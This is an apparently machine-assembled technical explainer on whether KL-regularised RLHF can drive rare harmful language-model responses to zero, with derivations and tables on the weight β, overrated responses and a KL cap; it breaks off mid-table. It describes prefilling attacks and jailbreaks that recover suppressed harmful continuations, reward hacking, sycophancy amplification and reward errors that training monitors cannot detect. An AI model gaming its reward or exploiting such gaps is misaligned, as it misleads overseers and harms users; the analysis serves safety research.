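# Can regularised RLHF eliminate rare harmful behaviour, and how does the guarantee depend on the regularisation weight?

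## What does it mean to eliminate a rare behaviour with a regularised objective?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, usually a large language model, on people's judgements of its output. To make a model safer, raters mark down insulting or dangerous answers, and training makes such answers less likely. Suppose a chatbot, asked about a painkiller, names a dangerous dose once in a hundred answers before training and once in a million afterwards. Whether training has eliminated the behaviour depends on what "eliminate" means and on how many people ask the question.

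### The objective

A language model takes a prompt and produces a response. In reinforcement learning terms, the prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the model's policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to responses given a prompt.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the training into three steps. Developers begin with a language model that can already follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences, typically by asking raters which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and use the answers to fit a reward model, a second network that gives any response a numerical score. In the last step, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards high-scoring responses.

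The reward model learns its scores from comparisons between responses. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a choice between two responses gives no precise information about how strongly the rater preferred one of them. A response that recommends a lethal dose and one that contains a clumsy sentence can each lose to a good answer every time, and those choices don't show that the first is far worse. The reward gap (how far below the acceptable responses the reward model scores a harmful one) therefore need not reflect how bad the harm is.

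Training does not maximise the score alone. The standard objective, in Lambert's notation lightly simplified, is to choose the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's response, r is the learned reward and E is an average over prompts and responses. The reference policy π₀ is the model before RLHF. KL measures how far the trained policy has moved from π₀, and the regularisation weight β sets how strongly the objective penalises this movement, so a larger β keeps the trained policy closer to the reference.

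KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a single prompt, it is the average, over responses that the trained policy produces, of the logarithm of the ratio between the trained policy's probability and the reference policy's:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

The sum runs over all possible responses; the objective averages the result over prompts. It is easiest to follow with only two outcomes. Let every response be either harmful or acceptable, let p be the probability of a harmful one before training (the reference probability) and q its probability afterwards (the residual probability). Then

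KL = q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

With p at 1%, and natural logarithms, the formula gives these values:

| Residual probability q | KL from the reference policy |
|---|---|
| 1% (no change) | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.0067 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.01004 |
| 0 | 0.01005 |
| 50% | 1.61 |

Removing the harmful response altogether produces a divergence of about 0.01, while making it common produces one about 160 times as large. The divergence is asymmetric because it averages over the trained policy's responses. It therefore heavily penalises responses that the policy now gives often and the reference policy gave rarely, but only lightly penalises responses that the policy has dropped. (For the same reason, it is not a true distance, although practitioners often call it one.) Removing a rare behaviour therefore incurs only a small penalty, since the total divergence is −log(1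 − p), which is roughly p for small p.

The penalty for removing a rare behaviour is small, but so is the gain, so whether removal improves the objective depends on the weight β. If the reward gap is 1, removing a behaviour of probability 1% raises the expected reward by 0.01. At β = 0.1 the penalty is about 0.001, so removal clearly improves the objective. At β = 1 the penalty is 0.01005, slightly more than the gain, so complete removal scores just below no change at all. Cutting the behaviour to about 0.4% scores better than either. The exact optimum has a simple formula, which gives some positive probability to every response that the reference policy can produce.

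### Why the penalty is there, and where the weight sits

According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), the main purpose of the KL term is to limit the effects of errors in the reward model by keeping the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which language models trained without the KL penalty often learned to produce nonsense that the reward model scored highly.

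The penalty applies to every departure from the reference policy, including those that remove a harm. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a larger regularisation weight β reduces the damage from wrong rewards on unfamiliar prompts, but it also holds the trained model closer to the pretrained one and lowers its performance. Anyone who wants to suppress a rare harmful response therefore has reason to lower β if the reward model scores that response correctly, and to raise it if the reward model is mistaken. Choosing the right weight requires some view about whether the score is correct.

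Results about the KL-regularised objective matter for current practice because they apply to the usual form of RLHF. Lambert wrote in September 2026 that "most RLHF implementations as of 2026" use a KL penalty towards a reference policy. This is an informed practitioner's judgement, not a count, and RLHF is now only one part of what developers do to a model after pretraining.

Comparing those results takes some care, because authors put the weight in different places. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, minimises

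λ · E[Harm] + KL(π ‖ π₀)

where Harm is a score between 0 and 1 for a complete response. The KL term has no weight here, and λ multiplies the expected harm. To see how the two forms relate, take the reward to be minus the harm score and divide the usual objective by β. What remains is (1/β) · E[Harm] + KL, to be minimised, so λ does the work of 1/β. A weight of β = 0.1 in one paper is λ = 10 in another.

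It is easy to confuse the two conventions, and doing so reverses conclusions. One of Young's theorems holds "for small λ", where small λ means little aversion to harm and a policy that stays close to the reference. Lambert's general formula for a penalised reward instead uses λ for the multiplier on the KL term, so a reader used to that convention might mistake Young's condition for weak regularisation.

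The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying both β and every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, so a β of 0.1 with a reward gap of 1 has the same effect as a β of 1 with a reward gap of 10. The ratio of the reward gap to β is therefore the quantity to compare across papers.

### Three meanings of "eliminate"

In the strictest sense, eliminating a harmful response means reducing its probability to exactly zero. The model then never produces it, however many responses it gives, whereas with even a small positive probability, the chance of producing it at least once grows with the number of responses.

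A weaker and more common standard requires the probability of the harmful response after training, averaged over the prompts that users send, to fall below a tolerance, the largest probability that someone is prepared to accept as safe. The right tolerance depends on the harm. A product may be able to accept one rude reply in ten thousand, but not one in ten thousand that recommends a lethal dose.

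Under the third meaning, a behaviour is eliminated only if its probability is below the tolerance on every prompt. The probability can be far above the tolerance on some prompts even when the average is very low. For example, two chatbots might each give a harmful response once in a million times overall. The first does so with probability one in a million whatever the user types. The second never does so on ordinary prompts, but one prompt in a million contains a phrase that always triggers a harmful response, so anyone who learns the phrase can get that response at will.

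If the average probability of a harmful response is at most τ, a prompt that makes up a share w of the traffic can still have a harmful response with probability as high as τ/w. When w is τ or smaller, the bound on the average places no limit on that prompt. The bound on the average also applies only to the mix of prompts used to calculate it, which users can change, whereas a bound on every prompt holds for any mix.

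Whichever standard applies, even a very small probability of harm can produce many harmful responses if a model is used enough. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, reports 1.2 billion weekly users. If each user received one response a week, and each response had a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, there would be about 1,200 harmful responses a week. At one in a billion, there would still be about one a week. For the expected number to be less than one a year, the probability would have to be below roughly 1.6 in a hundred billion. These figures are illustrations, not estimates of how any OpenAI model behaves. Many users ask for far more than one response a week, which raises the counts in proportion.

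### Averages and worst cases

The RLHF objective is an average, which is the main reason to doubt that it achieves the third kind of elimination. If a harmful response has probability one in a million and a reward gap of 10, removing it entirely raises the expected reward by 0.00001, which is too little to notice in the training curves. Training also relies on samples. In a run that draws a million responses, this one appears once on average, and there is a 37% chance that it never appears. If it never appears, the algorithm has no score for it and can reduce its probability only indirectly, through what it learns from similar responses.

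In a 2023 survey, Casper and colleagues wrote that RLHF seemed to improve a system's average performance but that its effect on worst-case behaviour was unclear. Their evidence was mostly jailbreaks, prompts that users write to get round a model's training, and they noted that nobody had designed RLHF to withstand an adversary. They were assessing what was known at the time, and they named theoretical analysis as one way to learn more. Much of the work on guarantees since then has taken that approach.

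More recent papers make stronger claims. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training makes a model less likely to use a harmful capability but doesn't remove the capability, so a suitable trigger can bring it back. If so, the probability of harmful behaviour could be tiny on ordinary prompts and large on others. The argument relies on studies of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, which appeared to redistribute abilities that a model already had. These studies give a reason to expect the same of safety training, but they don't show that it happens there.

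Young proves a narrower claim. A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a harmful response is the chance of a harmful opening multiplied by the chance of continuing from it. Suppose training cuts the chance of the opening to one in a million but leaves the chance of continuing at 90%. The response is now very rare, but in a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the opening words and the model continues them nine times in ten.

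Young shows why training would leave the 90% unchanged. The theorem applies only when the opening fully determines how harmful the complete response is. The choice of later tokens then makes no difference to expected harm, so the harm term gives no training signal at those positions. When the opening only partly determines the harm, as must often happen with real text, Young's bound allows some signal at later positions, and the signal shrinks as the later tokens make less difference to the harm. A developer who measured only complete responses to ordinary prompts would find a harmful response one time in a million and would have no sign of the 90%.

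## Can the KL-regularised optimum give harmful responses zero probability?

The KL-regularised optimum gives harmful responses some probability whenever the reference policy does, for every regularisation weight β above zero. This is true even if the reward model scores every harmful response correctly and training finds the optimum. The probability falls exponentially as β shrinks, so a low enough β brings it below any tolerance above zero.

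### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

A reward r(y) is the same number as β · log(exp(r(y)/β)), so it can move inside the second logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / [π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)] )

This looks like a KL divergence between π and the quantity in square brackets, except that the bracketed values don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z = Σ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β), turns them into a policy:

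π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π = π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. Lambert derives π\* in much the same way. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) states the last identity in this form for any reward with an upper limit.

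The optimum is an exponential tilt of the reference policy: it multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales. (Conventions differ here too. In *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), β is the inverse of the penalty's weight, so a larger β there means a stronger tilt.)

The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so π\*(y) is positive whenever π₀(y) is positive and the reward is finite. Ordinary language models meet the condition on π₀ because, as Dymetman notes, they typically give every possible sequence of tokens a nonzero probability.

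*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents the same fact as an advantage, because a model at the KL-regularised optimum gives every action nonzero probability and so cannot collapse onto a handful of outputs. Responses that the reference policy rarely gives therefore remain possible, whether they are good or harmful.

### How much harm remains

Now let every response be either harmful or acceptable, with the same score within each group and a reward gap Δ between them. Adding up π\* over each group and dividing one total by the other cancels Z and leaves

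q / (1 − q) = [ p / (1 − p) ] · exp(−Δ/β)

where p is the reference probability and q the residual probability. In words, the penalty lets training multiply the odds of harm by exp(−Δ/β) and no less. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, give the equivalent formula for a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, in which the odds of success rise by a factor of exp(1/β).

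Take a harmful response that the reference policy gives once in a thousand times, with a reward gap of 1:

| Weight β | Residual probability q | Roughly one harmful response in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,700 |
| 0.2 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 150,000 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 22 million |
| 0.05 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹² | 485 billion |

Halving β squares the factor by which the odds fall. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises that factor from about 22,000 to about 485 million.

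Solving the formula for β gives the largest weight that meets a tolerance τ. For small probabilities it is very nearly

β = Δ / log(p/τ)

If p is one in a thousand and τ is one in a billion, β must be about 0.072 or less. A much stricter tolerance requires only a slightly lower β, because the largest allowed β depends on the logarithm of τ. A β of about 0.056 meets the earlier limit of 1.6 in a hundred billion, which allowed less than one harmful response a year.

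The result is far more sensitive to the reward gap. If the gap is 0.5 instead of 1, a β of 0.072 leaves a residual probability of about one in a million, a thousand times the developer's tolerance. Comparisons between responses give little information about how much worse one is than another, so a developer has no strong reason to trust the size of the gap even when the reward model ranks everything correctly. Subtracting a harm penalty from the reward would widen the gap, but any finite penalty leaves q above zero.

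The gap also varies among harmful responses. Suppose that 99% of the initial probability of harmful responses belongs to those with a gap of 1, and the other 1% to a milder kind with a gap of 0.2. At β = 0.1, the total residual probability is then 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, about 31 times the figure in the table, and the milder kind makes up 97% of it. As β falls, the harmful responses with the smallest gap come to make up almost all of the residual, however rare they were at the start.

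All this assumes that the objective scores each response separately. Matrenok and colleagues also study an objective, meant for mathematics and programming, that counts a prompt as solved if at least one of k responses succeeds. They show that it has the same optimum as ordinary training with a different regularisation weight for each prompt, namely β divided by k · f^(k−1), where f is the probability of failure after training. If failure means a harmful response, f is at most one in a thousand and k is 4, the effective weight is at least 250 million times β. Removing a rare failure barely improves this objective, because a prompt still counts as solved when one of its four responses fails.

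### What a very small weight does to everything else

Lowering β removes more harm, but it also amplifies every other difference in reward. If β is low enough to cut the odds of harm by a factor of a million, the relative odds of two acceptable responses whose scores differ by half the reward gap change by a factor of a thousand. A mild preference among raters for one style of answer can then nearly eliminate the others.

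Dymetman shows that, for rewards of 0 and 1, the optimum approaches what he calls the filtered model as β approaches zero. The filtered model is the reference policy with every reward-0 output removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up in proportion. This is the ideal result for a harmful behaviour, since acceptable responses keep their relative probabilities, but no positive β reaches it. At β = 0 exactly, the objective allows zero probability, but every policy that always earns reward 1 scores as well as the filtered model, including one that repeats a single acceptable sentence.

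If the network cannot represent the filtered model exactly, as Dymetman expects of real networks, a small β steers training towards whichever achievable policy fails least often, however much it distorts the relative probabilities of valid outputs. In his example, three of five outputs are valid. One candidate policy is valid 93% of the time and keeps the valid outputs in their original proportions. Another is valid 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one output. We can calculate from his numbers that the second policy scores higher on the objective once β falls below about 0.064.

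The example shows that the preference can reverse, but it does not establish the β at which this would happen in a large language model. Still, 0.064 is close to the weights in the calculations above, which use rewards on a similar scale, so it would be unwise to assume that a developer can lower β to meet a strict tolerance without losing anything else.

### Why the last remnant stays

The penalty for removing a rare behaviour is tiny, as the values of KL in the previous section showed, so it may seem odd that the penalty prevents complete removal. The explanation lies in how KL behaves very close to zero. In the case of two groups, the objective changes with q at the rate

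dJ/dq = −Δ + β · log( p(1 − q) / [q(1 − p)] )

The first term is the reward lost by making harm slightly more likely. The second is the reduction in the penalty from moving back towards the reference policy, and it grows without limit as q approaches zero. For any Δ and β, this reduction exceeds the lost reward when q is small enough. Setting the rate to zero gives the odds formula again.

If β = 0.1, Δ = 1 and p = 10⁻³, raising the harmful response's probability q from zero to 10⁻⁹ lowers the expected reward by 10⁻⁹ and the KL penalty by about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, so the objective increases. It keeps increasing until q reaches 4.5 × 10⁻⁸.

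Matrenok and colleagues make the argument for any number of responses. Moving a small probability ε onto a response that had zero probability changes the expected reward by an amount proportional to ε. It also reduces the KL penalty by an amount that includes the term βε · log(1/ε), which exceeds any fixed multiple of ε when ε is small enough. A policy that gives zero probability to a response the reference policy can produce therefore cannot be optimal.

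Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, describe this property as a barrier because the derivative of the KL term has no finite value at zero, which keeps the optimal probabilities above zero. Some other divergences have a finite derivative there, and with those the optimal policy can give a response zero probability.

Despite the infinite slope, removing harmful responses completely lowers the objective only slightly. The policy that removes the remaining harmful probability q from π\* and scales up everything else has a divergence of −log(1 − q) from π\*. By the identity for J(π), it therefore scores lower than π\* by −β · log(1 − q), or almost exactly βq. In the example, this difference is 4.5 × 10⁻⁹, which is less than five billionths of the reward gap.

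The formula for q holds at the exact optimum, which no real training run reaches. A policy that falls short of the maximum by an amount s has a divergence of s/β from π\*. If s is one millionth of the reward gap, which would be remarkably precise optimisation, and β = 0.1, the probability of a harmful response could be as high as 3.1 × 10⁻⁶, about 70 times its value at the optimum. A policy with the same shortfall could also give harmful responses zero probability. A training run can therefore come very close to the maximum of the objective while its probability of rare harm is very different from the formula's value.

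Ordinary training also doesn't measure the objective precisely enough to detect the difference. Lambert explains that developers usually estimate the KL term from the model's own samples, by comparing the log-probabilities that the trained and reference models assign to each one. Neither the steep slope of the penalty nor the low reward therefore directly affects a harmful response until the model produces it.

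In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues trained a small language model on one prompt, with answers of at most two tokens, so that they could calculate the total probability of offensive outputs exactly. Standard reinforcement learning cut that probability quickly and then hardly reduced it further. A method designed to find bad outputs pushed it much lower, with nearly the same average reward. Their main runs had no KL penalty, so the penalty cannot explain the plateau. They attribute the plateau to how rarely a partly trained model samples bad outputs. A real training run may therefore stop well above the probability that the KL weight β allows.

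### A cap on KL instead of a penalty

A developer can also cap the divergence by maximising expected reward among all policies whose KL from the reference policy is at most ε. A KL penalty keeps the harmful response's probability above zero because every reduction in KL adds to the objective. With a cap, reducing KL further adds nothing once the policy is within the limit.

A policy can eliminate a rare harmful behaviour completely even under a very small cap on its KL divergence from the reference. Dymetman proves that the filtered model is the closest policy to the reference among those that never fail, with a divergence of −log(1 − p), where p is the reference's probability of failing. If p is one in a thousand, this divergence is about 0.001 nats, the unit of KL when the logarithms are natural. If there are only two scores, a lower one for harmful responses and a higher one for acceptable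 responses, the reward-maximising policy under any cap at least this large produces no harmful responses. Under a cap half as large, it produces them with a probability of about 1.9 × 10⁻⁴.

With more than two scores, harmful responses usually keep some probability. A policy that maximises reward will use the whole KL cap if more reward is available, and will divide it among all the changes that raise the reward. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) proves that whenever the cap binds in this way, the optimum is again an exponential tilt, with a strength that makes the KL equal to ε. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives the same form for a model that generates text step by step. A tilt of finite strength leaves every response with some probability, including the harmful ones.

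Adding a third kind of response to the example shows how large it can be. The reference policy now gives a harmful response with probability 0.001, an ordinary one with probability 0.899 and an excellent one with probability 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The cap on KL divergence is 0.1 nats, a hundred times what complete removal of the harmful response needs. The reward-maximising policy still gives the harmful response with probability 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, just over a quarter of the original probability. It uses nearly all of the allowed divergence to make excellent responses more common, because that adds most of the extra reward. A KL penalty with a β of about 0.88 would produce the same policy.

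The harmful response reaches zero probability only when the cap is loose enough for the policy to put all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) describes this policy as the limit of an infinitely strong tilt. If those responses have total probability m under the reference policy, the cap must be at least −log m nats. In the example, m is 0.1, so the cap must be at least 2.3 nats. With only two scores, m is 1 − p, which is why removing the harmful response took so few nats in that case.

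For real text, the required KL divergence can be very large. Suppose the single highest-scoring response is 100 tokens long and the reference policy gives each of its tokens probability one half. Putting all the probability on that response takes about 69 nats, and the resulting model gives the same answer every time. A modest cap permits a policy that removes only the harmful responses, but maximising reward under that cap does not normally select it.

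Practice often falls between the two methods. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) reports training a 7-billion-parameter model to be helpful and harmless with a target KL of 0.1. A controller adjusted β during training to keep the divergence near that target. At any moment, such a run is optimising an ordinary penalised objective with some positive β, and the optimum of that objective still gives harmful responses nonzero probability. Reporting the target KL instead of β doesn't show how small that probability is, because the same KL can correspond to very different values of β for different rewards.

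### How far a tilt can move any probability

Since the penalty and the binding cap both produce an exponential tilt, a limit on what a tilt can do applies to both. Huang and colleagues give one for rewards that lie between 0 and some maximum R. Up to constant factors, the KL-regularised optimum satisfies

exp(−R/β) ≤ π\*(y) / π₀(y) ≤ exp(R/β)

The bounds follow from the formula for π\*, and the exact optimum satisfies them without the constants. The ratio is exp(r(y)/β) / Z. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the numerator and Z both lie between 1 and exp(R/β), so the ratio lies between exp(−R/β) and exp(R/β).

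The lower bound holds for every reward function with range R, even one designed solely to suppress a particular harm. It doesn't require the reward to be correct, or the responses to fall into two groups. If R is 1 and β is 0.1, the optimum cannot make any response more than about 22,000 times rarer than it was, so a behaviour that starts at one in a thousand cannot fall below 4.5 × 10⁻⁸. This is almost exactly the value in the table, because an example with two scores that span the whole range is nearly the most favourable case for removal.

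If β is above the threshold R / log(p/τ), no reward function with range R can bring the harmful response's probability down to the tolerance τ at the optimum, even with better preference data. The developer has to lower β, widen the range of the rewards or start from a reference policy that gives the harmful response a smaller probability p. If β is below the threshold, the tolerance is attainable, but whether training meets it depends on the actual reward gap between the harmful responses and the rest.

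The upper bound allows an increase by the same factor. At β = 0.1, a response that the reference policy gives once in a thousand times, and that scores 1 point above every other response, rises to a probability of about 96%. This is how RLHF makes a rare but excellent answer common, and it would do the same for a harmful answer that the reward model scored just as highly by mistake.

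## What happens to a rare harmful response that the reward model overrates?

If the reward model scores a harmful response above the acceptable ones, the response is more common at the KL-regularised optimum than under the reference policy, whatever the regularisation weight β. The size of the increase depends on β and on the overrating margin g, the gap between the harmful response's score and that of the acceptable responses. Below a certain β, the harmful response makes up most of the model's output, even if the reference policy produced it only once in a million responses.

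### How a large error stays hidden

Suppose the reference policy gives a harmful response with probability 10⁻⁶, and the reward model overrates that response by 1 but makes no error on any other. The average error over the reference policy's responses is then 10⁻⁶, which is too small for an ordinary accuracy test to detect.

The response will probably also be missing from the preference data. A sample of 100,000 responses, enough for 50,000 comparisons, has about a 90% chance of not containing it. It would take about three million responses to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even if it does appear, a single comparison among so many may do little to correct the reward model's score for it.

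Huang and colleagues explain that a reward model fitted to enough comparisons is accurate on average over the responses of the policy that generated the data. It can still be badly wrong for a policy that gives more probability to other responses, which is the kind of policy RLHF is designed to produce.

Monitoring the training run doesn't reveal the error either. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study training in which an automatic checker accepts or rejects each response. They compare a world where every accepted response is correct with one where some are wrong. The checker gives the same verdicts in both, so the records of prompts, responses, verdicts and gradients have the same distribution, and no monitor that uses only those records can tell the two worlds apart. The same reasoning applies to a fixed reward model. The preference data in RLHF supply some of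 the missing information, but they provide direct evidence only about responses that raters saw.

### When the overrated response takes over

If every response is either acceptable or harmful and overrated by g, the odds formula for the optimum is the same as before with the sign of the exponent reversed:

q / (1 − q) = [ p / (1 − p) ] · exp(g/β)

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models, uses the same relation between any two outputs to explain reward hacking, where training raises the measured reward but makes the outputs worse.

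With p at one in a million and a margin of 1, the formula gives:

| Weight β | Probability of the overrated response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.2 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.1 | 2.2% |
| 0.072 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% |

The response reaches half of the total probability at very nearly

β = g / log(1/p)

The change around this threshold is abrupt. Halving β from about 0.108 to 0.054 takes the response from 1% of the output to 99%.

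The threshold comes from comparing the gain in learned reward with the KL penalty. A model that always gives the harmful response gains g in learned reward over the reference policy, and its KL divergence from that policy is log(1/p), or 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million response. If β · log(1/p) is less than g, this model scores higher on the regularised objective than the reference policy does.

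Rarity offers little protection, because the divergence grows only with its logarithm. A response with probability 10⁻¹² is a million times rarer, but its threshold is still half as high, at about 0.036. If its margin were 2 instead of 1, the threshold would be the same 0.072. The response that takes over as β falls is therefore the one with the highest score, however rare it was at the start. (When errors in the reward have no upper limit, the outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare, which is a separate problem.)

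If the tolerance τ is larger than the response's reference probability p, a developer can keep the response's probability below τ by keeping β above roughly g / log(τ/p), where g is the margin. For example, when τ is ten times p and the margin is 1, β must be at least 0.43. If τ is equal to p or below it, no β is large enough, because even a very strong penalty only brings the response's probability back to p.

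Huang and colleagues also explain why KL is a poor guard against this kind of error. They show that the average reward error under a trained policy is at most about

√( C · mean squared error under the reference policy )

where C, the coverage coefficient, is the average under the trained policy of its probability ratio to the reference policy. For a model that always gives the one-in-a-million response, C is a million and the mean squared error is 10⁻⁶, so the bound is about 1. That is also the actual error. Limiting the error therefore requires limiting C, but the KL divergence of 13.8 nats reflects only its logarithm.

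The penalty is weaker still when the harmful shortcut isn't rare. *ARMOR* (2026), which examines KL penalties in training for mathematical reasoning, notes that a model can collapse onto a narrow set of shortcuts without incurring a high penalty if the reference policy already contains them. If the reference policy takes a shortcut one time in ten, a model that always takes it has a KL divergence of only 2.3 nats. With a reward margin of 1, the shortcut makes up half of the output at a β of about 0.46.

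Harm can also persist if the reward model gives a harmful response the same score as the good ones. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) state in *Wrong the Same Way* that, at the optimum, the ratio between the probabilities of two responses with equal rewards is the same as under the reference policy, whatever the value of β. Suppose the highest-scoring responses have a combined probability of 10% under the reference policy, and one of them is a harmful response with a probability of one in a million. As β approaches zero, the probability of that harmful response rises to one in 100,000.

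### Two harmful responses and one weight

Lowering β makes harmful responses less likely if the reward model scores them correctly and more likely if it overrates them. If a model can produce both kinds, there is a limit to how safe any choice of β can make it, and we can calculate this limit from the odds formula alone.

Let one harmful response have reference probability p₁ and score m below the acceptable responses, as it should. Let another have reference probability p₂ and score m above them by mistake. As long as both remain rare after training, their residual probabilities are very nearly

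q₁ = p₁ · exp(−m/β)

q₂ = p₂ · exp(m/β)

Multiplying the two cancels the exponentials, so q₁ · q₂ = p₁ · p₂ whatever β is. Two numbers with a fixed product cannot both be smaller than its square root. No β can therefore bring both responses below √(p₁p₂), and the best β for the worse of the two makes them equal:

β = 2m / log(p₁/p₂)

Take a correctly scored response that begins at one in a thousand, an overrated one that begins at one in 100 million, and a margin of 1 for each:

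| Weight β | Correctly scored response | Overrated response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.2 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.174 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.1 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.05 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 83% |

With these starting probabilities, no single β can bring both harmful responses below about three in a million. As calculated in the previous section, a β of 0.072 would reduce the probability of the correctly scored response to one in a billion if there were no overrated response. But at that β, the probability of the overrated response rises from one in 100 million to about 1%. A single β could bring both below one in a billion only if the overrated response started at no more than one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵).

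The floor depends on the relative sizes of the two margins but not on m, so rescaling all the rewards doesn't help. If the overrated response scores only 0.2 above the acceptable ones while the other response still scores 1 below them, the best β is about 0.10 and the floor drops to about 7 × 10⁻⁸. Reducing the largest scoring mistakes therefore helps even when some error remains.

Harmful responses can become more common overall even when the reward model gives almost all of them low scores. In the example, the average score of the harmful responses, weighted by how often the reference policy gives them, is 0.99998 below that of the acceptable ones. But once β falls below about 0.087, harmful responses are more common in total than before training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves the general rule for any unwanted trait, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. The trait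 becomes more common if the average of exp(r/β) is higher among responses with the trait than among those without it, and when β is small, a few very high scores can dominate that average.

According to the same paper, amplification nearly disappears when the base model is confident enough of the facts that it almost always, or almost never, shows the trait. This holds for a mild tilt but not for a strong one. In the earlier table, the probability of a one-in-a-million response rises by only 0.015 percentage points at β = 0.2, but by 99.8 points at β = 0.05, because exp(g/β) is then far larger than a million.

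### An example with four responses

The squeeze assumes that the reward model makes a mistake. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which limited data cause the mistake, and ask whether any β copes with it. There is one prompt with four possible responses and a dataset of n comparisons. For n = 100, the numbers are:

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
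| Baseline | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 0.5% | 1 | 0 |
| Bad | 0.5% | 0 | 1 |
| Poor | 49% | 0 | 0 |

The learner knows that either the good or the bad response has reward 1, but not which, so it has only two candidate reward functions, the true one and the one in the last column. If neither rare response appears in the data, both functions fit equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. With 100 comparisons of two responses each, the chance that neither appears is about 13%.

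With so little data, nobody could expect the learner to find the good response. It could still match a policy that always gives the baseline, which is common in the data. Huang and colleagues therefore measure regret, here the true expected reward of always giving the baseline minus that of the trained policy. With the wrong reward function, the KL-regularised optimum gives:

| Weight β | Bad response | Baseline response | Regret |
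|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 71.9% | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 10.1% | 83.1% | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 59.6% | 40.1% | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.50 |

At a small β, the policy follows the mistaken score and favours the bad response. At a large β, it stays too close to the reference policy, which gives the poor response almost half the time. The bad response is as likely as the baseline at β = 1 / (2 log n), or about 0.109. This is the takeover threshold for a response that scores 0.5 above the baseline and has odds of 1 to n against it under the reference policy.

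Below this threshold, every response that the raters saw, including the baseline they preferred, becomes less likely than it was under the reference policy, and the lost probability goes to a response that nobody rated. Other researchers have observed something similar in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the formula for the optimum to fit a policy to preference data without training a separate reward model. The probabilities of preferred and rejected responses often fall together in DPO runs, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this kind of extrapolation can cause the drop.

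They claim that no β gives DPO a good result. The four-response example alone doesn't establish this, because a moderate β does fairly well in it. At β = 1 / log n, the regret is about 0.08 for n = 100 and about 0.01 for n = 10,000. The regret shrinks roughly as 1/√n, the rate they prove for their own alternative method.

The proof for every β adds a second prompt to make a moderate β a poor choice. The two prompts are equally common and share the same four responses and reference probabilities. On the added prompt, the baseline has a small reward of log 2 / (2 log n), and the other responses have zero reward. Both candidate reward functions are correct on this prompt. For n = 100, the baseline's advantage is about 0.075, so β must be fairly low for this advantage to affect the policy much.

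If β is at most 1 / (2 log n), the mistake on the original prompt causes regret of at least 1/16. If β is at least that value, the tilt on the added prompt can at most double the baseline odds of the better response. The policy then gives that response at most two-thirds of the time, and the regret is at least log 2 / (16 log n). Both bounds hold with probability at least 6%. They apply to DPO with or without an extra term that rewards imitating the reference policy's responses, which other authors had proposed as a remedy.

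For n = 100, the bound for a larger β is only about 0.009, but it falls slowly because halving it requires squaring the number of comparisons. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their construction doesn't show that DPO would still fail with unlimited data. The construction also depends on a tie that goes the wrong way and on a choice of reward functions that forces the learner to give a high score to a response it has never seen. A learner that could score both unseen responses low would avoid the mistake.

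### How much harm a KL cap permits

A cap on the KL divergence has the same weakness as a penalty. An overrated response can rise until the divergence reaches the cap, and if it is the only response with a higher score, the reward-maximising policy raises it exactly that far. For a response that begins at one in a million:

| Cap on KL | Highest probability of the overrated response |
|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.16% |
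| 0.1 nats | 1.2% |
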